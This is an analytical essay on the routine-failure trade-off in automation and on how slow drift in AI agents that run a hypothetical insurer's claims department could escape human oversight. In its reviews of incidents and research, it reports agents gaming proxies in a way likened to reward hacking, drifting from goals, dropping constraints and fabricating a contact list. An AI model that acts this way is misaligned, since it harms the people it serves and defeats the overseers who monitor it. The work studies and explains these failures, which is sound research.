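# Slow drift and the trade-off between routine gains and failure costs in automated functions

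## What the trade-off is and what slow drift means

When a machine takes over more of a task, people and machine together usually do the task better while the machine works. When it fails, the people who must step in cope worse than they would have with less automation. This is one of the best-known findings in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and researchers call it the lumberjack effect or the routine-failure trade-off. They have measured it mostly on failures that happen at one moment, such as when a guidance line points the wrong way and an operator has to notice and take over. Companies are now considering whether to hand whole functions, such as claims handling, purchasing or hiring, to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out work in many steps and act on their own decisions. Such a function can also go wrong slowly, with no single breakdown to prompt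 anyone to step in.

### A claims department run by AI agents

Suppose an insurer's claims department consists of AI agents. The agents read each claim, check it against the policy, decide whether to pay, and send the money or a refusal letter. The owners want the department to pay valid claims fairly. Fairness is hard to measure, so they watch a dashboard that shows the cost per claim and the average time to close a file. A few staff remain to answer complaints and take over if something breaks.

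One Tuesday a supplier changes the format of its repair estimate files. The agents misread the policyholder's deductible as the repair cost, and for a day they pay a few hundred dollars for wrecked cars. By Wednesday noon the complaints line has received more calls than in a usual month. Staff stop the agents, restore the old file reader, pull the list of Tuesday's claims and decide them again. The mistake is expensive and embarrassing, but everyone agrees on what happened.

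Now suppose that the format never changes. In January the agents refuse two of every hundred valid claims, and by September they refuse five. The extra refusals fall on claims with thin paperwork, where a refusal takes little time and few people appeal. Each refusal letter seems reasonable on its own. Cost per claim and closing time fall, so the dashboard looks better each month.

The example is somewhat ahead of current practice. Insurers are beginning to look toward AI agents as their next phase, according to Chris Newman, head of the insurance data-standards body ACORD (Blosfield, 2026, *Insurance AI's Next Test*). Claims managers would still rather have people make the decisions (Davis, 2026, *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*).

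### The lumberjack effect

The degree of automation is how much of a task a machine does. It rises as machines move into later stages of the work, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) listed as attention, assessment of the situation, decision and action in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA. Software that settles an insurance claim therefore has a higher degree of automation than software that only gathers the photographs and the policy for a human adjuster. The degree also rises as the machine gets more authority within a stage. A tool that chooses a settlement and pays it unless the adjuster objects within the hour has more authority than one that offers the adjuster several possible settlements. The imagined insurer is near the top on both counts.

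Routine performance is how well people and machine together do the task while the automation works as its designers intended. Failure performance is how well people do the same task when the automation stops or errs. The lumberjack effect is the finding that a higher degree of automation raises routine performance and lowers failure performance. Its name comes from the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) give the example of software that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. Surgeons with the more automated version should work faster and more accurately while the software is right, but their performance should suffer more when it is wrong. A pooled analysis of 18 experiments supports the pattern.

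Loss of situation awareness explains much of the fall. Situation awareness usually means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next, and *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies this definition to people who check AI output. For the insurer's staff, it would mean knowing how many claims the agents refused last week, on what grounds, and which claims they are likely to refuse next week. People who only watch a system tend to lose this awareness, and researchers have observed the loss even in experienced air traffic controllers.

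Wickens described three ways in which the loop between operator and machine fails. Operators may stop looking because the machine has been reliable, and so miss a fault. They may see that something is wrong but be unable to say what, because they no longer make the choices themselves. Or they may have lost the manual skill that the machine replaced. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the resulting problem an "irony of automation" in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents. The more the system can do, the less ready its overseer is when readiness matters. An adjuster who has not decided a claim for two years is badly placed to judge how well the agents decide them.

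*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) extends the lumberjack analogy to business processes, which include the work of a claims department. This extension is less secure than the analogy makes it seem. The 18 experiments included few real operators doing complex work, and a later study of professionals running a simulated nuclear plant found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues objected that the support system in that study never failed, so the study could not test the effect properly, but they acknowledged that whether the effect extends to complex workplaces is an open question.

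### Sudden or gradual, announced or silent

Descriptions of automation failure often run two distinctions together. One concerns speed, whether the gap between what a system does and what it should do opens at once or bit by bit. The other concerns notice, whether anything alerts an overseer to the gap. A silent failure is one that gives no alert, and it can be of either speed. All four combinations can occur in the claims department:

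| | Announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | The format changes; a check on incoming files rejects the new one and alerts the staff | The format changes; the agents misread the estimates and no alert sounds |
| **Gradual** | Wrongful refusals creep up; a monthly audit passes its limit and triggers a review | Wrongful refusals creep up while the dashboard improves |

The same format change appears in both cells of the top row because whether it is silent depends on whether somebody built a check for it. Unlike speed, which is a property of the failure itself, silence depends largely on how the system is monitored.

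Sudden failures without an alert are fairly common in both experiments and practice. In a robot-arm simulation that Wickens described, participants completed six trials with faultless automation. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so its guidance line led into a table, and the warning for nearby hazards also failed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents with AI agents into 12 kinds of failure. In one case, an agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. The publishing process didn't catch the mistake, and more than 170 applications were published with it.

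The gradual cases have a closer parallel in machine learning, where "concept drift" means a change in the data a model depends on, or in the relationships within that data. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes how a fraud detector can fail when a policy change brings a wave of new fraud tactics overnight, or get worse over months, with no immediate sign, as fraudsters adjust their methods. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), sudden drift has a precise timestamp, whereas incremental drift passes through intermediate steps, each perhaps too small to be statistically significant, with no distinct boundary between the old state and the new.

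Machine learning researchers thus use "drift" for sudden changes as well as slow ones. For an organization, it is more useful to define drift narrowly, as a gradual growth in the gap between what a function does and what its owners intend. Whether anyone notices the gap depends on the detection threshold, the size a deviation must reach before an overseer judges that something is wrong. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, a reanalysis of an experiment with 60 participants, defines the threshold as the loss of reliability at which the chance of a failure report reaches one half within a given period of monitoring. A large sudden failure tends to exceed such a threshold on its first day, but drift can stay below it for months while the damage adds up.

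Slow decline is only one way long-running agents go wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, finds that outcomes tend to split between runs that go well and runs that fail badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict. A department of agents might therefore drift for a while and then fail badly.

### Competence, proxy and objective

When the insurer's wrongful refusals rise from two in a hundred to five, at least three different things may have changed.

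The agents may have become worse at the work. When new policy wording arrives, or a run of storm claims with unfamiliar documents, they make more mistakes. This is a drift in competence, and the output can look as good as ever on the surface while it happens. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme case. Over 30 dialogues of 100 turns each, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty. A score for the stability of its answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the same dialogues, so an overseer relying on that score would have been misled. Most of the accuracy disappeared early, which makes this more a quick collapse than a slow slide, and runs in which the model worked from a verified summary of the task's state avoided it.

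A proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owners want, can also fail while the agents remain competent. Closing time is a good proxy while files close quickly because they are orderly and the decisions are clear, but it fails once the quickest way to close a file is to refuse a claimant who will not appeal. The agents may even have become better at closing files. *Agent Drift* (2026) compares this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its training measure but misses the purpose behind it. The paper notes that agents can drift this way without retraining, because the accumulated context of their work changes while the model stays fixed. To catch this, an insurer would need an independent measure, a check on the intended outcome that does not use the proxy. For example, an experienced adjuster could decide a random sample of refused claims afresh each month.

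The last possibility is that the agents' aim has changed. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as an unauthorized shift in an agent's governing objective. An agent assigned to read research papers has drifted if it begins to write and send emails. An agent that is fixing a login bug and also updates a related security library has only refined its task. Value drift in this strict sense would mean that the claims agents had come to treat low payouts as the goal. Owners could in principle distinguish this from proxy drift by replacing closing time with an audited fairness score. Agents that had only been pursuing shorter closing times should then change their behavior, while agents with a new aim would keep refusing claims wherever they could.

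An agent can drift from its objective by failing to act as well as by acting. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a trading agent under a "green" mandate that may buy polluting stocks or fail to sell the ones it already holds, and reports that the second lapse is more common. Drift can also depend on the instruction. In the experiments in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. Their violations tended to increase as context accumulated, so a check on the first day of deployment would have understated the problem.

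The three kinds are hard to tell apart from outside. Wang and colleagues describe how customers of an office vending business spent three weeks talking the agent in charge, a version of Anthropic's Claude, into price cuts and giveaways. It set prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. They classify this as goal drift, but by their account the agent was still working toward its original objective even as its decisions moved away from it, so the strict definition would not count this as a change of aim. The vending business's losses were a sign of trouble, but an insurer's accounts would show no such sign, because wrongful refusals save it money.

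Not every departure from the original instructions is a fault. If an insurer's agents start asking for more photographs after a wave of staged accidents, the department is adapting. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives the example of a military plan that changes because the intelligence has changed, and concludes that evaluators have no settled criterion for telling such adaptation from drift. A department can also drift from what its owners want without changing anything it does, for example if new management wants generous settlements and the agents carry on as before.

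### What a failure event supplies

The insurer's staff knew when that Wednesday's problem began because the supplier's change was dated. Nobody could date the rise in wrongful refusals as exactly, because February's figure, and perhaps March's, would have been within the normal month-to-month variation.

They also had a visible boundary, with the suspect claims beginning on Tuesday. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a hypothetical disaster response in which an agent that grades damage from drone images begins to diverge from human assessors while its confidence scores stay high. Software flags the divergence, a backup agent takes over the pending work, and people review the reports from the "affected window". The procedure is sensible, but it requires someone to know when the window began. Eight months of drift has no clear starting point, and most of the refusals during that time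 were correct.

By restoring the old file reader, staff returned the system to a known good state. Wang and colleagues observe that when agents adapt in unwanted directions, the drift is visible only by comparison with how the system should behave. Detecting it therefore requires a record of that behaviour. Even a good record may not be enough, because the January agents already refused two in a hundred valid claims and had never seen September's policies.

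Finally, the complaints line gave everyone a reason to intervene. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) compare crises that erupt, with a clear beginning and end, to "creeping" ones such as antibiotic resistance, whose symptoms are scattered and whose seriousness is hard to agree on. They point out that dealing well with a symptom can make matters worse, because attention then fades while the underlying threat grows. They write about whole societies, but something similar can happen in a claims department. A conscientious employee pays the one claimant who appeals and closes the complaint, and nobody counts the claimants who did not appeal. A problem that builds slowly can still end abruptly in a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation, and by then the insurer has months of refusals to answer for.

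This difference also affects the public record. Wang and colleagues coded 56 of their 695 incidents as accumulated drift in behaviour and 152 as errors that went undetected until they had affected later actions or people. They draw no conclusion about how often either happens, because their sources include only what people reported, and people have little to report when drift never produces an event.

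The failure half of the lumberjack effect describes people who take over after automation has visibly failed. In the drifting department, nobody takes over because no single moment prompts them to. Does a higher degree of automation still improve routine results and make failures more severe when the failure is this gradual? If so, is the increase in severity larger or smaller than in a sudden breakdown?

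## Experiments and simulator studies on sudden automation failures

Knowing what kinds of failure produced the lumberjack effect helps in judging whether it also applies to slow drift. The main evidence for the effect is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Wickens and three co-authors pooled 18 experiments. Much of the later dispute has been about what should count as an automation failure.

### The pooled experiments

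Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe studies whose results favoured a medium degree of automation, which keeps the operator partly involved. They also describe one in which people coped better after a total breakdown if their aid had been carrying out repairs itself, subject to a veto, than if it had only recommended them. The people whose aid carried out repairs had spent more time checking its diagnoses, but differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret.

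The 2014 team searched the literature from 1990 onward for studies that compared at least two degrees of automation and measured at least one relevant outcome. Wickens and colleagues have since described the entry rule as stricter, saying that a study had to measure performance on the automated task and either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before it. Not all 18 studies fit that description. One with airline pilots supplied a figure for routine performance only, and only nine measured how people coped after the automation failed.

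Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated, and the results from worst to best. They treated results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. For each experiment they then computed Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. They averaged tau across the experiments.

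| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

The routine benefit is the firmest result, since only one of the 16 experiments showed the opposite. The workload result is borderline. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four. Performance after a breakdown fell in five of the nine experiments that measured it, and the average was significantly below zero. Because tau uses only the order of the results, it measures how consistently people did worse but not by how much.

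The team then looked for the point at which more automation starts to harm performance after a failure. In six experiments that compared automation for gathering and analysing information with automation that also chose what to do, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The team's explanation is that people who choose an action themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps them when the automation stops. For the insurer, the boundary would lie between software that assesses the damage and software that proposes the settlement.

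This is the meta-analysis's best-known practical finding, but the evidence for the part about failures is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers in Berlin ran both. The boundary is plausible, but the team presented it as the result of a post hoc analysis.

### What failed in the space capsule

In one of those two Berlin experiments, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. Occasionally a valve jammed or leaked, or a sensor went wrong, and a master alarm came on. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

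Fourteen students did all this unaided. The other 42 had one of three aids. The simplest diagnosed the fault, the next also listed the actions to take, and the most automated carried out the actions once the student had confirmed its plan. The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aids in the middle three.

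While the aids worked, students who had one diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91 percent for the unaided group. Students with the most automated aid ordered the correct repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for those with the other two aids.

The first failure came at the end of the fourth block, when the aid misdiagnosed one extra fault. Eighteen of the 42 aided students followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The errors came from having an aid at all, since the degree of automation made no significant difference. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis with the simplest aid, seven with the middle one and five with the most automated one. Incomplete checking explains only some of the errors, because 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.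 Those 11 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error.

The second failure was the loss of the aid in the last block. Students who had used the two less automated aids kept the oxygen level within its limits better than they had in the first block, probably because of practice, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than before. The share of correct diagnoses and the time needed to reach them showed no such difference, and Manzey and colleagues called the signs of a loss of performance weak. Under the meta-analysis's method, however, two tied groups followed by a worse one give a tau of −0.82, so a modest decline on one of three measures counted as one of the steepest falls in the sample.

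For a claims department affected by slow drift, the wrong diagnosis is the more relevant of the two failures, because nothing alerted operators to the aid's mistake. The 2014 team, however, counted only performance after complete breakdowns, when operators had to take over the task, as failure performance. They treated following wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness.

The airline pilot study also tested wrong advice. According to Manzey and colleagues, pilots had one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft, and they did worse with inaccurate advice than with no aid. Their performance fell more with the aid that recommended a response as well as identifying the icing. So the experiments give conflicting results on whether a higher degree of automation makes people more likely to accept an error that looks like ordinary output.

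In a follow-up experiment, Manzey and colleagues examined how people's reliance on an automated aid develops with experience. Failures of the aid affected reliance more than a run of reliable advice did. If that holds outside the laboratory, one visible mistake would affect overseers' reliance more than months of plausible refusal letters.

### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results would carry over to professionals. In a 2018 conference talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they went back to four older studies connected with the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme.

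In a 2009 study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators supported it when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data, video and simulator logs for moments when operators had lost track of the plant's state. They found 17 probable cases and had experts examine them, but did not find the decline they expected. In a 2002 experiment with automated operating procedures, automation made routine work more efficient, but the degree of automation had no effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that most participants in that experiment were engineers rather than licensed operators, and that participants worked alone and did not have to use the aid.

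In a 1998 study, researchers tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, using records of how often and for how long automatic devices had run. They could get almost any ranking, depending on the formula. An insurer would have the same trouble judging how automated its claims handling was if its automated agents refused small claims without a human check but only drafted letters for large ones.

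The strongest challenge came from a second 2002 experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a control room and models the whole plant. Their computerised procedure system could run at four degrees of automation, starting with fully manual.

Skraaning and Jamieson later described the scenario in more detail, in a rejoinder to 15 commentaries in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. For about half an hour, crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open, so the crews had to close a separate block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a pump, then brought the faulty relief system into use again. Finally,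 the reactor shut down automatically and the relief system opened once more. Each time, the crews had to close the block valve quickly to keep the plant from losing coolant.

The degree of automation did not significantly affect how quickly or how well the crews responded, or their workload. Their situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

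Wickens and colleagues objected mainly that the support system never failed. In the scenario, a valve broke, and a better aid for managing faults ought to help people manage them as long as the aid itself keeps working. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure conditions. With only eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real difference. Wickens and colleagues also objected to the awareness measure, which asked crews to rate how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also pointed out that the operators had reported more trouble staying in the loop as the degree of automation rose.

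In response to the objection about sample size, Jamieson and Skraaning added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. This raised the study's statistical power to 0.94, meaning a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time or task performance. This weakens the objection, but the added scenarios do not address the complaint that the support system never failed.

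The dispute resumed in 2024, when Mica Endsley, whose work shaped the usual definition of situation awareness, criticised the study again. Endsley accepted that a stuck valve was a realistic failure for the experiment, but objected that awareness was measured only at the end of the scenario, when crews might already have worked out what had happened. Endsley also argued that crews would expect a valve fault after meeting the first one, and that they had no competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson responded that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, so crews had to keep it in mind. They also reported that many crews did not find the block-valve solution quickly, that some never solved the scenario, and that all crews had other work accumulating. In their view, the lumberjack model makes a universal prediction and cannot be defended by listing conditions under which it might not apply.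 They think operators' opinions are worth recording but may have other explanations, such as unfamiliarity with the new automation.

The crews' results are evidence against a simple rule that more automation always leaves professionals less able to cope. They are much weaker evidence about drift, because the test procedure gave the crews a chance to see the fault in the first half-hour, whereas no one at the insurer runs a test that would expose a wrongful refusal. Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident and incident reports often show the same problems as the laboratory studies. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, had already questioned whether frameworks that rank automation by level are useful for designing highly automated systems.

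### Recent air traffic experiments

Newer laboratory work has also found slower responses to failures after people work with a higher degree of automation. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave participants a simulated air traffic control task. Software helped them detect conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. When the software failed to resolve a conflict, participants had to prevent it themselves, and those who had worked with the lower degree of automation did so faster.

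The result fits the lumberjack effect and comes from a task with a clear answer. A conflict between two aircraft also has a deadline, since they will soon pass each other safely or too closely. Nothing similar shows that a refusal was wrongful unless the claimant appeals.

Some experiments define the start and end of the failure even more sharply. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, which appeared in May 2026, describes a 24-minute air traffic simulation with three equal phases. Participants had advanced tools in the first phase, ordinary tools in the second, and the advanced tools with malfunctions in the third. The sector held more than 15 aircraft on average, with up to three conflicts at once. This is a sensible way to compare people's responses under different conditions, but the failure starts and ends on the experimenters' schedule.

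### Which failures researchers have tested

Skraaning and Jamieson argue that the dispute over the nuclear study exposed a wider confusion about what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) reviews three aviation safety events and proposes a taxonomy, which they revised after the commentaries. They wanted to include more than failures of the automation itself, but not every unexpected behaviour, because that would leave researchers unable to agree on what an experiment had tested. The taxonomy has four broad groups, and the last column of the table here applies each to the claims department.

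| Kind of failure | How it arises | In the claims department |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation itself breaks, through faulty hardware, a programming error or a loss of power | The payment software crashes |
| Systemic | Bad inputs, clashes with other systems or conditions outside its design lead working automation astray | Agents misread a supplier's new file format |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design hides what the automation is doing, or presents it as more capable than it is | Staff can see how fast files close but not why claims fail |
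| Human or organizational slip | People set up, understand or use the automation wrongly | A manager switches on the wrong refusal rule |

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show why systemic failures should be a separate category. Skraaning's (2024) presentation slides, *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describe automation that worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. An engineer who inspected only the software could conclude that nothing had failed.

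Active automation can hide a component failure in the system it controls by continually compensating for its effects. This systemic mechanism is particularly close to drift. Skraaning and Jamieson cite the example of Air Transat Flight 236, an airliner that ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001 and glided to a landing in the Azores. One of its engines had a fuel leak, and for a time an automatic transfer of fuel from the tail masked the loss from the wing. On Aeroflot Nord Flight 821, the automation compensated for abnormal control conditions until it disengaged, and the crew then had to deal with them.

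Compensation like this makes a gradual fault look sudden to the operator, because the readings stay normal until the automation reaches its limit or someone switches it off. The same thing could happen in a claims department if its agents kept closing times steady by refusing more of the difficult files as the paperwork got worse. Managers would learn how bad the paperwork had become only when they stopped the refusals.

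Another category in the taxonomy covers automation that fails to detect a component failure and keeps pursuing its general operating goals. This resembles an agent that keeps reducing closing times after they have stopped reflecting good service. But Skraaning and Jamieson classify failures by mechanism, not by speed. They list Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed in the Everglades in 1972, under accidental deactivation of automation. The aircraft lost height gradually while its crew dealt with a landing-gear light. An overseer therefore cannot tell from a failure's category whether it will happen suddenly.

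The best count of the failures experimenters use comes from Kanaan and Donmez's review of 164 studies of vehicle automation, one of the commentaries to which Skraaning and Jamieson responded. They placed 93 failure events in the taxonomy. Of these, 82 involved automation entering an unexpected or hidden mode and 22 were takeovers that elementary failures could have caused, so some events must have been counted in both groups. Only two studies used systemic failures.

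Kanaan and Donmez suggested several reasons for this narrow choice. Researchers may have to guess how new technology will fail, lack the money to build realistic scenarios, choose failures for convenience, or have research questions that do not require variety. Their review also corrected Skraaning and Jamieson's suggestion that experimenters relied almost entirely on a sudden, unexplained loss of function. Hidden modes were far more common, at least in driving research. None of the 15 commentaries defended the usual failures as representative of real work.

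Skraaning's group has begun to test systemic failures directly. In its simulator of a small modular reactor, operators work one at a time through scenarios in which automation hides plant faults, keeps working toward its set goals without detecting the faults, or counteracts another automatic system. The researchers first want to learn whether such failures impair operators' performance, and then what would help. Skraaning and Jamieson concede Endsley's point that the taxonomy is not yet based on evidence that people respond differently to its categories.

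Even a systemic failure can be sudden. Standard experiments in this field make slow drift hard to study, whatever mechanism they use. Sessions last minutes or hours, so the experimenter has to make the failure large enough to matter within that time. Experimenters usually start timing when the fault occurs, and their main measure is how quickly or how well people respond to it. Drift has no such starting point, and the return to manual control can be measured only if people have taken over.

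Another difference is that a student in the space-capsule experiment could discover the wrong diagnosis by checking one fault against the instruments, while the insurer's problem shows only in the rate of refusals across many claims.

Psychologist Shayne Loft told Skraaning and Jamieson that most studies of this kind, including Loft's own, present a fixed number of randomly placed failures, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence settings Loft has observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and experienced operators learn when to expect trouble. Drift could make what they learn misleading. An overseer who learned in January which claims the agents handle well might still be relying on that knowledge in September.

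None of these experiments shows how the degree of automation affects the chance that anyone notices a problem building up over many decisions. Measuring this would require an experiment in which reliability falls in small steps and participants must judge for themselves whether anything has changed, and only a few researchers have run one.

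## Theory: how the trade-off changes when there is no failure event

Few experiments have studied gradual failure, so any prediction about the drifting claims department has to start from argument. Writers in several fields have made relevant arguments, and they disagree. Some treat drift as an ordinary automation failure, which a higher degree of automation should make worse, as it does other failures. Others expect drift to look like improvement in the numbers that owners watch, so nobody sees a failure to respond to. A more optimistic argument is that a slow problem leaves more time for repair than a fast one. Most of these writers had something larger or smaller than an insurer in mind, and some never discuss drift, so applying their arguments to the claims department takes extra steps.

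### Drift as an ordinary failure

The argument for applying the lumberjack effect to drift starts from a broad definition of automation failure, used by human factors researchers who built the effect into software for predicting operators' performance. Like Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy, their definition covers bugs, broken hardware and conditions outside the design. It also covers automation that does what its designer intended but not what its user expected, as the claims agents did. The definition does not require a failure to happen quickly.

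The most developed of these models has four inputs: the degree of automation, its reliability, how conspicuous the sign of failure is, and whether the aid stops giving advice or gives wrong advice. The drifting department scores badly on the first three. Its degree of automation is near the top of the scale. In January its agents decided 98 of every 100 valid claims correctly, so staff had little reason to expect trouble. The only sign of failure is a refusal rate that moves by a fraction of a point each month, and someone has to compute it first. If the model's logic holds for slow change, the lumberjack effect should be strongest under drift.

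A further argument for this view does not depend on anyone's awareness. Automation that chooses an action, unlike automation that only diagnoses, must weigh the harm of different mistakes as well as get the facts right. The researchers give the example of a medical assistant that recommends a treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. It has to weigh the harm of unnecessary treatment against the harm of leaving an illness untreated, and there is no reason to assume that it weighs them as the physician or the patient would. The same is true of insurance claims. An insurer can check software that estimates damage against the eventual repair bill. Software that decides whether to refuse a claim because of thin paperwork applies some view of how bad a wrongful refusal is, and the insurer has no later bill to check that view against. A higher degree of automation therefore adds decisions in which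 the function can depart from its owners' priorities without making any factual mistake.

The models predicted people's behaviour well in the experiments that tested them. For 36 trained operators of a simulated robot arm, predicted and actual responses to a failure correlated at 0.97 across three degrees of automation. A high correlation is easy to get with only three conditions, but the models did rank the conditions correctly.

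These models are hard to apply to drift because they treat noticing as a response to a discrete visual event, such as a changed symbol on a display. The chance of noticing depends on how much time has passed since the event, and people who miss it in the first five or ten seconds will probably miss it altogether. In the experiment that tested the four-input model, the failure was the sudden absence of a diagnosis and repair advice that operators had come to expect. A refusal rate that climbs by a quarter of a point a month has no such starting event, so the models cannot give a detection time for it. Even someone who accepts that drift is a failure by definition still has no way to calculate how much worse a higher degree of automation makes it.

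### Drift that looks like success

Researchers who study the risks of AI have described a different difficulty, in which a system's results look good even though it isn't doing what people want. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning will widen an existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, trial and error can find which message will make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

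Christiano expected people to choose proxies for what they care about, and expected those proxies to match it less well over time. A police force, for example, would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but eventually it would do so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers would disagree about whether things were going well.

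In the essay, Christiano also conceded that people will for a time overcome these problems by recognizing them, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. He was pessimistic about a later stage, when finding better proxies has become too complex for human reasoning and people hand that job to trial and error as well. A claims department with a few remaining adjusters is still at the early stage. The essay therefore gives an insurer good reason to expect its dashboard to mislead, but much weaker reason to expect that nobody could fix it. The essay argues from first principles and has no data on how quickly proxies stop tracking what they are meant to measure.

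Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and labour has to keep them reasonably content, and its officials and soldiers can question or refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI systems replaced the human participants, these constraints would weaken. A whole system could then drift away from human interests while each AI in it met its local goals.

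A claims office loses something similar on a smaller scale. A human adjuster under pressure to close files quickly may still balk at refusing an obviously honest claimant, complain to a colleague, or phone the claimant for the missing receipt. When agents take over the files, the insurer loses people who have a reason to object as well as people who know what is going on. The experiments behind the lumberjack effect measured only the loss of people who know what is going on; a student supervising a space capsule, for example, had no reason to object to what the oxygen system was trying to do.

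*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the account closest to an office setting. It describes "shared-understanding drift": as agents in a common environment keep adapting to one another, their shared vocabulary, conventions and files gradually stop matching the facts or the instructions, even though each agent reasons validly from what it has. Unlike an error that cascades from one agent to the next, this drift has no first mistake and no decision point. The report also uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions. No single step causes such harm, so better records would not reveal one.

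Reid and colleagues' example does not fit their definition perfectly. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent could not find the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the rest took as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The episode began with a fabrication on a particular day and ended within the week. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such drift can be fast or gradual. Having no failure event and being slow are therefore separate properties, although the drift in the claims department has both.

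Selection can make drift worse. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes how coding agents lose their constraints as they work. For example, an agent told not to delete anything outside the login code may store and retrieve that instruction imprecisely, and end up with an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. Optimization may then favour the runs that look successful because the constraint has weakened. An insurer that tries several versions of its agents and keeps the one with the lowest cost per claim could unintentionally select for wrongful refusal.

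Suppose the average valid claim is worth $3,000, and the agents come to refuse 500 more valid claims a month than they did at the start. The insurer's payments fall by $1.5 million a month, and the dashboard adds that sum to the savings from automation. An owner who compared this department with a less automated one would see a large routine advantage, but part of it would be money owed to claimants. The routine gains in the lumberjack effect would look larger than they are, and the failure costs would not appear because nobody had recorded a failure.

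The same proxy would also improve during a sudden failure. If a new file format made the agents refuse a fifth of all valid claims overnight, closing times would improve too, but staff would find out because so many people complained at once. The speed of a rise in wrongful refusals matters because a slow rise never gives anyone a strong reason to look beyond the dashboard.

### Drift that leaves time to correct

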